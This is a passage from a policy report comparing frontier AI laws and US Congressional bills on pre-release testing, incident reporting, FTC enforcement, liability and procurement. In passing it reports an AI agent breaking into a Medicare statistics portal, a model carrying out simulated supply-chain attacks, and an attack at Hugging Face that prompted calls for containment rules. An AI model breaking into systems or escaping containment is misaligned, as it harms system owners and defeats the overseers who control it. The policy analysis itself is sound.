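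| **Power to stop a release** | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |
| **Maximum penalty** | None announced | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Status in December 2026** | In use | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force | Begins 1 January 2027 |

California's law, SB 53, would have helped with missing safety reports. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, and a large developer that did this today with a frontier model would be breaking the law. Google would also find it harder to defend its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model "experimental". SB 53 exempts a model that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate it, but Google had opened Gemini to anyone with an account.

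The laws would have made less difference to the Medicare breach. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that broke into a statistics portal and hurt nobody probably falls outside this definition. Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the breach, the report would have gone to an office in California, not to the Australian government.

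None of the three laws would have required Anthropic to give UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. They also would not have required GPT-6 Astra's developer to tell the model's first users that it carried out simulated supply-chain attacks far more often than its predecessor. SB 53 requires a company to summarise its own risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part, but not to compare the results with those of its older models.

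A legislature that wanted both disclosure and early testing would therefore need to add something like the CAISI agreements to SB 53. Some federal proposals would do roughly that.

### The bills in Congress

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed the bill closest to a compulsory version of the CAISI agreements, which Belmore names as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

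The 30-day limit is generous. If the 30 days had started when OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach, a report sent as late as the company's warning to Australia could still have met the deadline.

The 45-day reviews would also give a board a lot of work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. If five developers each released models at that rate, the board would be reviewing three models at a time on average. A board with the American testing centre's present budget could hardly keep up.

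Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on 29 September. Roll Call reports that he thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and preferred a role for "independent judges". Cruz also wanted a federal law to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves when they could raise their share price.

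Cruz is open to some forms of federal power over releases. He has been negotiating another bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Stan, the draft would let the government block some unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the negotiators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

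On paper, this goes further than Warner's bill, which, according to published accounts, does not include a power to block a release. Cruz's objection therefore seems to be mostly about who decides and what happens to state laws. A duty of care would also avoid writing particular tests into the statute, but a company might not know what counts as "reasonable" until a court rules, perhaps years after the release.

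The senators had not published a text, and they disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. In late September Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the testing in the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories. The programme would assess the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control. As introduced, the bill would ban developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley presents the bill as a modest step, saying that the administration was already doing some of this informally and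 that he wanted "a little more process around it". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which the two senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

### Access without a power to block

Some proposals would make testing compulsory but let the company decide whether to release the model. Warner introduced one in July 2026, two months before the board bill. Under it, developers would give the National Security Agency a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The agency would offer guidance, which companies could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

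The July bill defines a frontier model by its abilities instead of the computing power used to train it. It covers a model that performs well on dangerous tasks or "could be modified to" do so. This would catch a small model with unusual skills, which the computing thresholds in Europe and California might miss. But a developer would find it harder to tell in advance whether its model was covered, and the official tests for coverage could change.

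A company that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's guidance, or about $3 million a month. Before enforcing this, the attorney general would have to give the company notice and seven days to comply, so a company might be able to release a model first and hand it over during those seven days. King & Spalding points out that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the agency hasn't finished within 21 days, or how a company could dispute the results.

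OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has enough expertise. CAISI would recommend fixes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

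Compulsory publication would improve on the present agreements. If testers found a serious problem and the company launched anyway, customers, journalists and courts would know. But in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. An administration that disliked testing could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget. Khan also thinks that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent than the new industry of private assessors that OpenAI proposes.

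OpenAI's blueprint also has a gap in its wording on incidents. Companies would report critical incidents "involving deployed models", but the Medicare breach involved an internal model, as did most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published the blueprint before either event. The blueprint separately proposes regular outside assessments of internal deployment, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's sandboxes but would not have required the company to tell anyone about a breach.

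According to Khan, Anthropic asked for more eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, proposing a system like aviation's in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is closer to California's law. Large developers would publish safety frameworks that cover, among other things, whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They would undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Accounts of the bill do not mention government access before release. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed to add language on containing AI systems, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language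 in FRONTIER Act*.

| Proposal | Government access before release | Power to stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warner's safety board bill** | At least 45 days | None reported | No override reported |
| **Warner's July bill** | At least 21 days | No | No override reported |
| **Senate duty-of-care draft** | Unsettled | Yes, with a challenge in court | Overrides them |
| **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** | Through Energy Department testing | Bans deployment by companies that do not take part | No override reported |
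| **FRONTIER Act** | None reported | None reported | Overrides those on AI development for three years |
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | Yes, with a deadline for CAISI | No | Overrides those on the same frontier risks |

A House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. That could help during an incident like the one at Hugging Face if someone noticed it, but it would do nothing about open-weight models running on other people's machines.

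### Why Congress has not acted

Republican leaders have mostly objected to regulation in general. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said in September that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China, but none of the six proposals is a moratorium. The strongest objection to Warner's bill would be the burden of 45 days' access, which would be small if companies could use that time for their own final tests.

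Trump argued on social media that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. It does have some, and used it to impose export controls on Anthropic's models, but critics of unofficial licensing object to this kind of improvised use.

The dispute over state laws is harder to settle because both sides have a practical point. Companies would prefer one set of rules to fifty. OpenAI argues that the states have already worked out the main elements of frontier regulation, so Congress should adopt them nationally and override state laws on the same risks. The similarity between the California and New York laws supports the claim that the states have worked out the main elements. But it also weakens the case for overriding state laws, because a company that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the other. That case would be stronger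 if more states passed conflicting laws.

Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop tests, and nobody yet agrees how to measure some of the risks. In the meantime, companies could be free of SB 53 before a federal replacement is working. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was running, but companies would then have to prepare for both.

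The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws would last three years, which would limit the damage if the federal rules proved weak, although three years is a long time in AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's objection that the draft behind the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan replied to such criticism in September by saying the bill should "just be the start". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes an override if the federal standard is too weak.

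Many senators share at least some of this reluctance. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt to stop states regulating AI, according to a statement from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order, and Sen. Brian Schatz's office announced a bill to repeal the order.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto any bill that Congress passes.

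### Between a promise and a statute

Existing law can give a voluntary agreement some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception, for example if a company advertises that it tests every model with outside experts and then skips the tests.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs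 its models.

Facebook's history shows how FTC action against deceptive statements can work and how slow it is. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In 2012 it finalised an order that settled charges that Facebook had misled users about privacy, and the order bound the company's later conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. AI companies could release many generations of models in the seven years that passed between the order and the penalty.

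Consumer protection law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, or none. A company that never claimed to give governments early access cannot mislead anyone by refusing it. The FTC can pursue unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, but to prove a practice unfair it has to show substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. This is hard to show for a danger that hasn't yet caused any harm.

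Liability also applies only after harm has occurred, but it can still affect a release if the company expects to pay damages. A voluntary test might strengthen a later lawsuit, because a company that released a model after reading a government warning would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Some lawyers might therefore advise companies to refuse the test. A law requiring testing would remove that option.

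OpenAI's blueprint rules out "blanket safe harbors", meaning general protection from lawsuits for companies that follow the rules. Khan observes that the blueprint leaves the rest of the liability standard to Congress. A House Democrat has proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

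Government purchasing could work faster. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, or buy products that rely on them for sensitive work. No company would have to submit a model, but one that didn't would lose a large customer. This policy would have less effect on a developer that sells mainly to consumers, and almost none on a foreign company with no federal contracts.

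The US government already attaches conditions to its AI purchases, though these are not mainly about dangerous abilities. MeriTalk describes a budget office directive that gave agencies until March 2026 to make sure their AI was "truthful" and did not favour certain ideologies. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) has announced a bill that would stop agencies buying systems that can generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Similar conditions could require a CAISI evaluation.

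Governments can also easily misuse their purchasing power. According to Sen. Mark Warner's office, the "supply chain risk" dispute began when Anthropic resisted demands for unrestricted military use of its models. A published rule that applied to every supplier would be harder to use against one company than a decision made during a contract dispute.

Governments could also write the terms of voluntary agreements into law once companies have tried them. The signatories of the September accord accepted that this might make sense "over time". Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, wants the industry to design its own rules first, perhaps with a form of certification, and Congress then to "codify some of them". King & Spalding reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed with companies an industry regulator like FINRA.

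AI companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, and California's SB 53 made companies publish and follow them. The EU imposed similar requirements in more detail and with much larger fines. In both cases legislators could copy a practice that companies had shown to be workable, which supports the view that voluntary agreements are a useful first step. But both laws have the same weakness as the frameworks, because companies still do much of the deciding about how much risk is too much.

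### Whether enforcement has changed a release

No enforcement action under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act seems to have delayed or stopped the release of a frontier model by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the laws don't work, because the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect, the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and SB 53 does not include a power to block a release.

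The laws may also have affected releases without being enforced. A company that expects to publish its risk assessments on launch day has a reason to finish them first. Outsiders would rarely know if this delayed a launch, because the company doesn't have to announce it. The best-known decision not to release a model is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI attributed to its own tests, not to a legal duty.

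Governments have used other laws to change the availability of AI models. In the clearest American case, the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer.

European privacy regulators did something similar in 2023. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data and adding an age check. That June, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard because the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there in July with some changes.

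These cases concerned privacy and national security, and neither regulator in Europe was testing for dangerous abilities. But the Irish regulator delayed a Google launch by about a month mainly by asking for documents, which suggests that an agency can sometimes make a company wait without a formal licensing system. Google had good reason to answer, because the regulator could order it to stop processing Europeans' data and fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.
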